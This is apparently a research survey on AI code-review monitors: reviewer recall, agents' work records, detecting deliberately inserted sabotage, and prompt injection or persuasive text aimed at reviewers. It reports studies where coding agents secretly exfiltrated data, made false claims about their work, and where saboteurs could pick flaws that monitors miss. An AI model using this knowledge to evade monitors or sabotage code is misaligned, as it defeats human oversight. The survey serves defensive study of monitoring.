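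Carefully written tests can also pass incomplete solutions. *Veritas* (2026) examined 106 programming tasks whose hand-written checks it considers the strongest of the official ones it looked at. The researchers removed one block of changed lines at a time from each task's reference solution. In 36 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions still got full marks.

Security fixes often have to pass a narrower test, which replays a known attack to see whether it still works. *CodeMechanic* (2026) produced 51 patches that stopped the attack, but manual checking showed that 17 of them broke something the program was supposed to do. As *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) points out, a patch can pass by switching off the affected feature or by blocking only the input used in the demonstration. In the second case, slightly different attacks can still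 work, even though the passing test makes the vulnerability look fixed.

Software maintainers apply a broader standard. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed AI-written patches for three projects. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for how often they rejected human-written fixes that the projects had accepted. Some objections were about style, but others were that the patch did not solve the problem or broke other code. The patches came from models released between 2024 and 2025, so the share rejected may be lower for current agents.

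A failed test does not prove that the code is faulty either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict because their authors wrote them to check one particular solution. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to 500 SWE-bench tasks, then corrected the new tests for 53 of them because those tests required details specific to the reference solution. Sometimes the software that reads the test log records the wrong result. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, fixing such software changed the recorded outcome of 79 patches on one version of SWE-bench and 64 on another, overlapping version.

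Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested how AI reviewers handle patches that look right and pass the usual tests. They used 90 Django patches that had all passed SWE-bench's tests, and labelled 55 wrong, mostly because they failed the stronger SWE-ABS tests. The reviewers were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which could read the repository and run their own tests. The table below shows the share of wrong patches each reviewer accepted at different effort settings.

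| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

At every setting, Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct patches, so its improvement did not come from rejecting more patches overall. Its average cost per review rose from about 4 cents at low effort to 12 cents at high effort. Even at its best setting, Opus accepted nearly half of the wrong patches, whereas Farrag's reviewers accepted only 0.8% of buggy programs. The patches here change a large project, and the sample excludes any fault that the usual tests would have caught.

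Some acceptances may have been reasonable, because the labels could be too strict. A model that compared the failing tests with the original issues judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only six of the 55 wrong patches. For 32, it found no such requirement. The reviewers were given the issue but not the stronger tests, so they had no information about the extra requirements. Without those 32 patches, 23 wrong ones remain, too few to establish that higher effort helped.

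## Giving the reviewer the coding agent's work record

The reviewers of those Django patches could read and run the finished code, but they had no account of how it was written. If an AI agent wrote the change, its work record provides that account. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reviewer finds more faults when it can read this record. The records in the study contain the user's request, with the task and its constraints, and the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. The order of the entries is also informative, since a failed test followed by an edit and a passing rerun shows what went wrong and how the agent dealt with it.

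Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Needs in Code Review*, identify which of a reviewer's questions a coding agent's work record can answer. They propose a short summary that lists, for each function the agent edited, whether the agent searched for uses of it, how many of the results it opened and whether any test exercised them. The summary would also separate the agent's statements from tool outputs and mark whether a passing test belongs to the project or is a script the agent wrote. They have not yet tested the summary on reviewers.

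### A statement the reviewer could test

cattrs is a Python library that turns plain data into typed objects. Given the text "1", for example, it can build an `Inner` object whose field `x` is the number 1. Developers can override this by registering a hook, a function of their own that cattrs should call whenever it builds an object of that type.

In one task, GPT-5.5 had to add partial structuring, which keeps the valid fields of a damaged record and reports errors for the rest. Eight steps in, the agent wrote that it would build a separate path next to the existing conversion code. It said the new path would still pass individual fields to the registered hooks, "which preserves custom hook behavior".

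The reviewer tested that statement. It registered a hook that ignores its input and always returns `Inner(999)`, then ran both conversions. In simplified form:

```
structure({"x": "1"}, Inner)           gives Inner(999)
partial_structure({"x": "1"}, Inner)   gives Inner(1)
```

The agent's statement was false because the old path called the hook and the new one bypassed it. `Inner(1)` looks like a correct conversion, and a reviewer with no reason to think about hooks could easily accept it. The reviewer got that reason from the message and the evidence from the test run.

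False statements of this sort are common. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 records from four open-weight models and found an average of 191 checkable claims about the task in each. At least 9.6% of these were false. The models were wrong more often about how existing code behaves (13.5%) than about what the task required (5.5%). For example, one agent stated that a configuration loader would call a new validation method. The loader never called it, so the program accepted settings it should have rejected.

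Two thirds of the 188 incorrect patches traced back to at least one false claim. But only about one in 26 false claims in the failed runs was related to a defect, and 96.7% of the successful runs also contained false claims. A reviewer that treated every false claim as a sign of a flaw would therefore flag nearly every patch. It has to work out which claims the finished code depends on. Wang and colleagues could also see the models' full reasoning, which commercial models typically don't reveal, so an operator's records may contain far fewer claims to check.

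### Building the list of known problems

Luo and colleagues first looked for public projects that had both work records and human reviews, but found few review comments, so they generated the comments instead. A model receives the request, the initial version of a change and the version the project merged, and writes the comments that would explain the difference.

The test of this procedure used 100 human-written pull requests, each with an initial commit, reviewer comments and one further commit. In one from the networking library Alamofire, the first version tried to import an Apple framework on Linux and Windows, where it may not exist. The second version excluded both systems from the import. GPT-5.5 used the two versions to write a comment that matched the human reviewer's. Over three rounds, it recovered an average of 102 of the 126 human comments (81%), and every comment it wrote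 matched a human one.

The review data comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks. According to Epoch AI, the tasks span 91 open-source repositories, and hand-written checks test what each program does, regardless of how the agent built it. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each attempted every task, which produced 339 implementations, each with a record of the agent's work. GPT-5.6 Sol then compared each implementation with the benchmark's reference solution and wrote 882 reference comments.

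The 81% figure is weaker support for these 882 comments than it appears. In the human pull requests, the second version revised the first, usually because a reviewer had objected to something, so the difference between the two versions was a good guide to the objection. A DeepSWE reference solution was written by someone who never saw the agent's code, and the two can differ because they follow different but equally valid designs. Only 51 of the 882 comments explain why an implementation failed the benchmark's checks.

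The reference solutions may not all be correct either. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran them against the benchmark's own checks soon after its release, and four of the 113 failed for unknown reasons. Later versions may have fixed this.

### Recall with and without the record

GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed all the code, using the review commands of Codex CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Three models wrote the code, so the two review tools gave six settings. In every condition the reviewer could inspect the diff and the repository. GPT-5.6 Sol also decided which review comments matched the reference list. It counted a match when the edit that resolved one comment would also resolve most of the other.

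Luo and colleagues compared review without the record with five ways of supplying it. In the simplest, the reviewer could open the full record. The "messages" condition kept the request and everything the agent wrote, but dropped the tool calls and outputs. In another condition, the reviewer read the full record before looking at any code and noted whatever seemed useful. In "adversarial scrutiny", the reviewer judged the code first, then searched the record for assumptions and test results that might challenge its judgement.

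In the most elaborate method, called the map, the reviewer turned the record into a list of questions, typically eight, before looking at the code. For each question, the reviewer cited the events behind it and named a place in the code, an input that might break that code, and a way to check. The reviewer then ran up to ten checks with help from other agents, and a separate pass looked for faults using only the code.

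The table gives recall, in per cent, for the main conditions.

| Code written by | Review tool | No record | Full record | Messages | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 27.89 | 31.55 | 36.06 | 36.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 16.22 | 15.14 | 16.76 | 18.92 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Codex | 26.90 | 28.95 | 30.41 | 36.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | Copilot | 26.76 | 33.52 | 37.46 | 38.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Copilot | 16.76 | 16.22 | 21.62 | 18.38 |
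| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Copilot | 23.68 | 29.82 | 31.87 | 33.92 |
| Mean | | 23.03 | 25.87 | 29.03 | 30.35 |

The full record improved recall in four settings and lowered it in two. The declines were two known problems in one setting and one in the other, out of 185, so they could easily be chance. The reviewers' tool calls returned only about 10% of the record's text, so the 25.87% reflects having a record available and is only weak evidence of how a reviewer would do if it read the whole record. Leaving out the coding agent's tool calls and outputs, which are probably most of the text, worked better than offering everything.

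Three repeat runs of one setting (GPT-5.5's code in Copilot) suggest the gain there is real. Recall averaged 27.1% without the record and 34.7% with all of it, and every run with the record beat every run without it. The messages and the map each gave 36.7%, so the map's small lead over the messages in the main results may be partly luck, at least for the list as a whole.

The record helped least when GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its own code. Across both review tools, review with the map found only eight more known problems in that code than review without the record, out of a possible 370. When the same model writes and reviews the code, the author's reasoning may add little to what the reviewer would have thought of anyway, or the two may share a misunderstanding. OpenAI's reviewer likewise found fewer of the known problems in code by Codex than in code by people. Another possible explanation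 is that GPT-5.6 Sol's code had about half as many known problems as the others' and that these were harder to find. In either case, a team that uses one model to both write and review code should expect less than the average gain.

The reviewer found more known problems with the record, but not because it made more comments. Across the six settings, it made a total of 1,945 comments without the record, 1,890 with the messages and 1,994 with the map. It found 22 known problems per 100 comments without the record and 29 with either the messages or the map.

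### The request and the extra checking

Reviewers without the record also had no description of the task, because the request is part of the record. Every other condition included it. This is a serious flaw in the comparison, because a reviewer who doesn't know what the code is supposed to do can hardly notice that part of it is missing. GPT-5.6 Sol had the request when it wrote the reference comments, so some of those comments presumably concern requirements that are hard to guess from the diff.

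The study has no condition that gives the reviewer only the diff, the repository and the request, so it doesn't show how much the rest of the record adds. In the closest earlier test, by Hu and colleagues, the issue text helped older models find the faulty line only slightly or not at all. That was a different task, and the effect here could be much larger. Most teams already show their reviewer a pull request's title and description, so they should expect a smaller gain than the six or seven points in the table.

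Luo and colleagues show that the maps draw on more than the request. In the maps, 98.6% of the 4,928 questions cite a tool call or a tool output. But a question can cite an event without depending on it. A reviewer might come up with the same question from the request alone and then cite a file the agent happened to open.

In one of their examples, the question does seem to come from the agent's work. The task was to add a setting to FastAPI, a framework for web services, that turns on automatic answers to OPTIONS requests. Routers, which group a service's addresses, can be nested, and an inner router with no setting of its own should follow the outer one. The agent had failed a test about which setting takes priority, repaired the code and then passed all 11 tests in the group. The question in the map was whether the repair still worked when routers were nested or reused. The reviewer tried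 an inner router with no setting inside an outer one with the feature on, and the service refused the request. The code had stored "no setting" as "off", so the outer setting no longer had any effect.

The map also gives the reviewer more work. The reviewer plans its checks, runs them, brings in helpers and adds a separate pass over the code, using about four times as many input tokens as review without the record. Some of the advantage may come from this effort, which could raise recall even without a record. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna found far more bugs at its highest effort setting in the study by Yang and colleagues. A fairer comparison would give a reviewer without the record the same budget and have it write its questions from the request and the diff.

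But effort can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial scrutiny used about twice as many input tokens as the messages condition and reached a lower mean recall, 27.08%. The messages condition is the better evidence that the record's contents matter, since it used barely more tokens than review without the record, if one allows for the missing request.

The map did not replace ordinary review. In each of the six settings, review without the record found between 13 and 29 known problems that the map missed. These made up 140 of ordinary review's 428 catches, or about a third. Some of them would probably be different if the same reviews ran again, because a model does not find exactly the same faults each time. Even so, running both reviews and merging their comments would have raised mean recall to 38.3%. The study doesn't report how much two ordinary reviews would find together.

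### Faults that made the code fail

The 51 comments that explain a failed check are the most relevant to a monitor, because they describe faults with a demonstrated effect. GPT-6 Astra picked them out by comparing each reference comment with the result of the benchmark's checks. The table gives mean recall on these comments and on the other 829. (Two comments belong to a check that ran out of time, and the comparison leaves them out.)

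| Condition | Failure explained | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 22.90% | 22.79% |
| Messages | 30.81% | 28.59% |
| Reviewer's own notes | 31.65% | 27.40% |
| Adversarial scrutiny | 32.49% | 26.47% |
| Map | 40.40% | 29.73% |

The map leads the messages by almost ten points on the faults that caused failures, but by only about one point on the other comments. The larger lead is the best argument for the extra work the map involves. It probably arises because each of the map's questions names an input that might break the code, and a failed check is such an input.

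However, the sample is small. Two tools reviewed each of the 51 problems, so there were 102 chances to catch one, and a rise of 17.5 points corresponds to about 18 more catches. The mean also gives each setting equal weight, no matter how few of the 51 problems it contains. If one author's code had only five, a single extra catch in one setting would raise the mean by more than three points. Luo and colleagues do not give the counts by setting, and their repeat runs do not cover this group separately.

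### False alarms and misleading entries

Luo and colleagues report neither precision nor a false-alarm rate, because their list of known problems is incomplete and they have no set of sound code changes.

Guo and colleagues had six models review GPT-5.4's patches with and without official test results, and also tried giving them the agent's full work record. The full record did not give any of the six models its best balance between catching defective patches and accepting good ones. Qwen 2.5 32B caught only 17% of the patches with missing code. These reviewers are older than GPT-5.6 Sol and, unlike it, could not run anything to test the agent's statements.

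The record can still help such a reviewer a little. For the Django patch that let the number 1 through, Llama 3.1 8B accepted the diff in all five votes, but with the full record its majority answer was "uncertain". The record shows that the agent wrote a new test for the change but never managed to run it.

Records also contain failures unrelated to code quality, such as a missing program or a command the system blocks. One such error led a reviewer to reject four of five correct patches. Qwen 2.5 72B rejected many correct patches because the agent's own commands had failed, even when told in the prompt that the official tests had passed.

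Reassuring entries in the work record can mislead a reviewer into accepting a bad patch. *R2E-Gym* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to judge whether an agent had solved a task. The model's accuracy was 68.0% with the patch alone and 71.8% with the patch and the record, but leaving out the agent's written thoughts removed almost all of the gain. On one failed attempt that the model wrongly accepted, its attention was highest on passages where the agent listed its achievements and said the fix worked. Attention is only a rough guide to why a model gives an answer, but there is good reason for a monitor not to treat such passages as evidence, because the agent under review writes them.

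The messages condition contains the same kind of text and still improved recall. This may be because GPT-5.6 Sol could check each statement against the code, while the small model had to answer yes or no directly from the text.

### Tokens, time and cost

Luo and colleagues report the median review for each method in each setting. The next table averages each method's six medians. Costs are based on OpenAI's standard prices from September 2026 and cover the whole review, including the time spent on notes or a map. The paper gives no costs for the full record without further instructions.

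| Condition | Mean recall | Input tokens | Output tokens | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 23.03% | 285,000 | 4,900 | 2.1 | $0.45 |
| Messages | 29.03% | 299,000 | 6,100 | 2.3 | $0.52 |
| Reviewer's own notes | 27.83% | 447,000 | 7,400 | 2.7 | $0.72 |
| Adversarial scrutiny | 27.08% | 629,000 | 7,800 | 3.2 | $0.86 |
| Map | 30.35% | 1,202,000 | 14,200 | 4.8 | $1.58 |

Over a million tokens can cost so little because most of the input is text the model has already processed, which OpenAI bills at a lower rate. The review tool also affected speed. A map took 3.2 to 4.1 minutes in Codex and 5.3 to 7.1 minutes in Copilot.

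Reviewing 10,000 changes would cost about $4,500 without the record, $5,200 with the messages and $15,800 with the map. Adding the messages costs roughly 40 cents for each additional known problem found. Going from the messages to the map costs about $25 for each further one, because the price triples and the reviewer finds only a few more.

The map looks like better value when only the faults that caused failures are counted. Compared with review without the record, each additional fault caught then costs about $43 with the map and about $6 with the messages. These are rough figures from a small sample of ordinary mistakes, in code where such faults were common. Each catch would cost far more in code where they are rare.

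## Detecting flaws that were inserted on purpose

The faults in those agents' code were honest mistakes, as were nearly all the faults researchers have used to measure the effect of context. Some of these researchers' findings should also apply to sabotage. The spending-limit change lets the same payments through whatever its author intended, and the reviewer needs the payment code to confirm the fault either way. But sabotage changes which flaws the reviewer encounters and how their author behaves.

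### Why recall on honest mistakes may not carry over

A benchmark's recall is an average over different kinds of fault:

```
recall = sum, over the kinds of fault, of
         (share of faults of that kind) × (recall on that kind)
```

The average share of honest mistakes that a reviewer catches depends on which kinds programmers tend to make. A saboteur can choose a kind of flaw that the reviewer often misses, so the share of sabotage caught can be far lower than that average. In the test by Lu and colleagues at Kuaishou, for example, reviews using slices that followed a value through the code caught a larger share of the security errors than of the logic errors.

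The same arithmetic affects how much context seems to help. In *AACR-Bench*, 15.5% of the known problems needed information from outside the changed file. Suppose a reviewer catches 20% of those problems and 45% of the rest, for an overall recall of 41%. If wider context raised the 20% to 40% and changed nothing else, overall recall would rise to 44%, a gain that looks too small to justify the extra expense. But the reviewer would catch twice as many flaws from someone who inserts only those that depend on code outside the changed file.

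A deliberate flaw may also look more like ordinary code than a mistake does, because its author wants the change approved and has thought about how it will look. Sabotage is much rarer than honest error, so false alarms are a bigger problem.

A deliberate flaw has to serve a purpose, and some purposes require code that honest changes seldom contain, such as an instruction to send passwords to an unknown server. Reviewers do much better on such openly malicious code than on flaws that could pass for mistakes, so good results on one are weak evidence about the other.

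### Planted bugs can be easier or harder than natural ones

Researchers seldom have real sabotage to test with, so they plant bugs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared planted and natural bugs in the same 42 hardware designs, written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The natural bugs came from AI models' failed attempts to write the circuits, and the planted ones from changing a single operator in a correct version. Twelve models judged each design against its specification without running it. They missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted bug in 9 of 504 (1.8%).

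Ten of the twelve models did better on planted bugs than on bugs a model had produced itself. Mahmud suggests that one changed operator is easy to see, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. The size of the gap may owe a lot to one weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, which accounts for about 30 of the 59 missed bugs on the full benchmark of 114 designs.

Llama also sometimes flagged a buggy design for the wrong reason. It labelled 74% of the buggy designs "buggy" but correctly explained the defect in only 41%. Someone checking a report with a wrong explanation might look for the wrong defect, fail to find it and approve the change. Across all twelve models, the models identified the real defect in 94% of their catches.

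*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) found that human reviewers had more trouble catching inserted bugs than errors ChatGPT had made itself. The study tested CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI introduced in June 2024 and trained to point out errors in ChatGPT's answers, on two sets of Python code. For one set, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and checked that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The other set contained ChatGPT's own errors, which people had already noticed while rating its answers. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average.

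The two studies probably disagree because they selected their bugs differently. In the hardware study, a simulator exposed the natural bugs, so the set could include bugs that no reader would have noticed. In OpenAI's study, a person had already caught every natural bug, while the contractors had a reason to prefer bugs that were hard to catch. A saboteur has the same reason, so the contractors' bugs are a better stand-in for sabotage than bugs made by changing a single operator, which are a poor one.

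CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. Raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but 63% of the time on natural errors. CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs and learned to leave out types of error that were rare among them. Tuning a monitor on inserted flaws could create similar gaps in what it reports.

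McAleese and colleagues also trained models to give a single score for whether code had been tampered with. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the critics still described the inserted bug about 54% of the time. This fits the evidence from ordinary code review that a written list can include findings that a single verdict leaves out.

It is also unclear whether planted bugs look artificial. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) asked Python programmers with more than five years' experience to tell bugs injected by a model from natural ones, and found no evidence that they could do so reliably. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) argue in *BugPilot* that models asked to break code on purpose produce unrepresentative bugs. They instead had agents add features and collected the accidental bugs. Models trained to fix bugs did 2% better with 1,200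 examples from this collection than with 3,000 from other datasets. Neither result measures how easily a reviewer finds the bugs.

### Sabotaged research code

*Research Sabotage in ML Codebases* describes ASMR-Bench, an April 2026 benchmark that tests whether auditors can detect sabotage that changes a research project's conclusion. It uses nine machine-learning codebases, each with an honest version that confirms the original research's main result and up to two sabotaged versions that lead to a different conclusion. The auditor receives the research paper and a codebase that has a 50% chance of being sabotaged, then estimates the probability of sabotage and proposes five fixes in ranked order.

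The main score is the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen sabotaged codebase gets a higher probability of sabotage than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The fix rates show how often the auditor located the sabotage.

| Auditor | AUROC | Correct first fix | Correct fix among five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
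| People helped by models | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |

The human auditors had 15 minutes to read the paper and an hour and 45 minutes to examine the code, and they were given an audit by GPT-5.2. They relied heavily on models to understand the code and felt they had too little time. No group worked without models' help, so the results don't show how much difference that help made.

An AUROC of 0.77 would be low for a monitor that has to avoid false alarms. If the scores for honest and sabotaged codebases followed bell curves of equal width, then

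```
recall = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − z)
```

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and *z* is about 2.05 for a false-alarm rate of 2%. Recall at that rate would be about 16%. This is only a rough guide, because Gemini often gave probabilities above 90% or below 20%, which does not fit a bell curve well.

The auditors often struggled to judge intent. Real research code contains bugs and odd choices that look suspicious, and the auditors had to decide whether each was sabotage or an honest mistake. Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors were too suspicious, putting most of their sabotage probabilities above 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed mostly below 50%, even when it had proposed the correct fix. A code-review monitor can avoid part of this problem by reporting faults without judging intent. For such a monitor, the fix rates matter more than the AUROC, but they are not reassuring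 either, since the best auditors failed to locate almost half of the sabotage with five attempts.

They did much better on errors in code or mathematics than on unsound research choices. Gemini's five fixes included nearly all the code and mathematics errors. Results from ordinary code review may therefore apply fairly well to sabotage through coding errors, and less well to bad decisions implemented correctly.

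Sabotage written by an AI model was easier to locate than sabotage written by a person. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the sabotaged versions, the best auditor's first fix was correct in 68% of cases, compared with 42% for the versions written by a person. The best AUROC was similar, at 0.80. A benchmark that uses model-written flaws could therefore overstate how often a reviewer would find flaws written by a skilled person.

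With only nine codebases, small differences between auditors mean little. The task also differs from code review because an auditor has to search a whole codebase, while a monitor given the sabotage as a diff would have much less to examine.

ASMR-Bench tested models with three levels of context: the paper alone, the code without running experiments, and full access to experiments. The best result came with full access, but the post gives no scores for the other two conditions, so we can't tell how much the code or the experiments added.

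### Developers working with a sabotaging agent

A monitor's warning prevents harm only if someone acts on it. *Coding With "Enemy"* (ICML 2026) had over 100 developers work with a coding agent that had a hidden task. The agent ran on one of four models (GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.7, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro), and each session took about five hours. Ninety-four percent of the developers failed to detect the sabotage.

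The Research-Driven Engineering Leadership newsletter article *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?* gives more detail. The 107 developers built an online shop in Python in five stages, each of which had to pass automated tests. The agent's hidden task was to send invented personal data to an outside address. In one condition, a cheaper model monitored the agent and displayed security warnings. It flagged 16 of 19 attempts.

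| Condition | Sessions | Developer committed the malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 88 | 83 |
| Monitor gave a correct warning | 16 | 9 |
| Monitor gave no warning | 3 | 3 |

In the monitor condition overall, 63% of the 19 sessions ended with the malicious code committed, and the last row follows from that figure.

The monitor clearly helped, since developers kept the sabotaged code out in seven of 19 sessions with it and five of 88 without it. But more sabotage now got through because developers did not heed warnings than because the monitor missed it. The monitor caught 84% of the sabotage and developers heeded 44% of its warnings, so 37% of the sabotage was stopped. If more context had made recall perfect and developers had responded as before, that share would have risen only to 44%. If they had heeded every warning, it would have been 84%. Context that helps a monitor show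 developers that a flaw is real may therefore help more than context that slightly raises recall, though the study did not test this.

In six of the nine cases where developers ignored a correct warning, they did so because they had barely looked at the code. Others asked the agent about the suspicious code and accepted its answer. Developers also judged the agent by whether the tests passed, and their trust in it rose during the session.

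The 11 people who caught the sabotage had started with less trust in coding agents than those who missed it (3.18 versus 3.56 on a five-point scale). One of the four models succeeded at sabotage in 82% of sessions, less often than the others, because it sometimes revealed its intent in messages the developer could see. Most participants (70%) wanted a monitor to propose a fix and wait for approval, and only 9% preferred a warning alone.

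Research-Driven Engineering Leadership concludes that seniority didn't make people less likely to ignore a warning, because six of the nine who ignored one had more than three years' experience. That is close to the 70% among all participants. But only four of the nine had a security background, compared with 86% of all participants. If both figures define a security background the same way, knowledge of security may well have helped people take a warning seriously.

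The researchers gave the agents the hidden task, so the results don't show how often agents sabotage code unprompted. Every session contained the same kind of attack, and the researchers tested only one monitor design. The study therefore measures the effect of adding a monitor, but not what context the monitor needs.

### Context and openly malicious code

The hardware study and the CriticGPT study did not vary context either. Each gave its reviewers short pieces of code, with no repository to search. The clearest comparisons come from work on malicious software, where the reviewer has to decide whether code is an attack.

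Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, checks its own pull requests for attacks with a tool called BewAIre. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes an early version that read the diff and some background, such as the author and the type of repository. On several hundred real and simulated changes, its accuracy was 99.3% and its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of malicious changes it caught and the share of harmless changes it cleared) was 93.5%. These figures imply that it caught about 87% of the malicious changes. It caught every malicious commit linked to a set of known attacks on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages.

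The company receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, so the tool's reported false-alarm rate of 0.03% would mean about three false alarms weekly. The first prototypes had a rate of over 10%. Lamb and colleagues lowered it over six months, mainly by improving the prompts and data and by listing safe patterns to ignore. The tool's verdicts were worse on very large diffs, so it splits those diffs into chunks and flags the whole change if it flags any chunk.

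*From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes a later version of the monitor that adds much more context. A cheap model first screens the diff. If it finds anything suspicious, a stronger model investigates as an agent that can open files, compare commits, check dependencies and look up the author's history. On 690 test diffs, false alarms fell from 17 to zero and accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.86%.

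Those figures correspond to 18 errors before the change and one after. Seventeen of the 18 were false alarms, so one attack escaped before the change and one still escaped after it. The extra context removed false alarms but caught no additional attacks. The agent sees only the changes that the first model flags, so an attack that looks suspicious only in wider context never reaches it. Doutre and colleagues encountered this problem when the first model accepted web addresses that imitated Datadog's own, and they added an automatic check for such addresses.

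The comparison also changes the model and the instructions, so the improvement may not all come from the context. Zero false alarms in at most 690 sound changes is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, using the common rule that the 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of changes. At Datadog's volume, that would be around 40 false alarms a week.

Doutre and colleagues compared several ways to give an agent the code of whole packages, which are often much larger than a pull request. They scored each method by multiplying the share of correct verdicts by the share of runs that finished without an error. Giving the agent the full package if it fitted scored 94.1%, two ways of splitting large packages scored 93.7% and 94.9%, and giving the agent a map of the files so it could open what it needed scored 95.2%. The map did better mostly because it eliminated failed runs, since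 its verdicts were no more accurate than the best alternative's. It also reduced cost. With only one package in 20 going to the agent, the company estimates about 2.5 cents for a package of median size and 7 cents for one larger than 90% of the rest. All the packages in this comparison were malicious, so the results don't show how the methods affect false alarms.

Only one of these studies varies the input while keeping the model, instructions and test cases the same. *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a small older model, on 2,537 npm packages in three forms. The first was the whole package, split into pieces of 500 tokens. The second kept only the statements that could run before a sensitive operation, such as starting another program. The third kept only the statements along the path from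 a sensitive data source to a place where the data could do harm. The system flagged a package if any piece scored at least 0.8 for malice.

| Input | Median tokens | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole package in pieces | 3,594 | 55.5% | 87.1% |
| Statements before a sensitive operation | 358 | 60.5% | 96.0% |
| Statements on the path of sensitive data | 228 | 72.9% | 96.2% |

The model caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms when it received less than a tenth of the code. Cutting a package every 500 tokens can separate the steps of an attack, and a package with many pieces has more chances to trigger a false alarm. The selection also helped identify malicious packages, because the third method kept 73.7% of the lines with sensitive operations in malicious packages but only 9.4% in harmless ones.

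However, the method extracted code from only 1,453 of the 2,600 malicious packages that Nguyen and colleagues tried to process, and the comparison omits the rest. If the omitted packages were counted as missed, recall would be 41%. The selected code is therefore a useful addition to a reviewer's input, but a monitor that saw only this code would have nothing to review for many attacks.

### The xz backdoor

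In March 2024, the software developer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression program. It affected the ssh server, which handles remote logins, on some Linux systems. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) recalls noticing over several weeks that ssh logins used a lot of processor time and that valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, was reporting problems. A login attempt that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. Freund, who was not a security researcher, found the backdoor by looking for the cause of these problems rather than through a review of the source code.

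The first clues came from how the installed program behaved. A diff does not show that behaviour, and an agent with read-only access to the repository cannot measure it. An agent that can run code could time a login before and after an update, but it would need a reason to do so. ASMR-Bench's auditors could run experiments, but none of these studies tests whether routinely measuring speed and memory use helps a reviewer notice an inserted flaw.

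## Which context an attacker can write

Freund found the xz backdoor by following up his own measurements. A code-review monitor works mostly from text written by other people, including the author of the change under review, so extra context can mislead the monitor as well as inform it.

### Instructions and data in one prompt

An operator gives the monitor instructions, such as to report any security flaw, and then the material to review. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens. According to GitHub's *Application card*, Copilot code review combines the code changes, the pull request's title and description, and the team's custom instructions into a single prompt. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, a guide for teams that run their own reviewer, has a sample prompt that puts the review instructions above a line of dashes and the pull request's title and description below it. Nothing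 forces a model to treat the dashes as the end of the instructions.

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input that changes its behaviour in a way the operator did not intend. It is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website passes a visitor's input to its database, which runs it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and values separately, so that the database never runs a value as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark which text is data or train the model to put the operator's instructions first, but these measures only lower the risk. David C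 suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Text can also mislead a model without instructing it. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) found that persuasive text beside a change can make an AI reviewer less likely to reject it. Filters that remove hidden commands do not protect against false explanations in visible text.

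It is hard to tell how common such attacks are. The security foundation OWASP (2026) ranks prompt injection first on its list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working so hard to prevent these attacks that few clear cases become public. The low count could also mean that practitioners overrate the danger. Either way, the count is a poor guide in code review, because a reviewer leaves much the same record whether it clears a change rightly or wrongly.

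### Who writes what

| Context | Who can write it | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Diff | the change's author | what the code does, by tracing or running it |
| Title, description and commit messages | the author | statements about code it can open |
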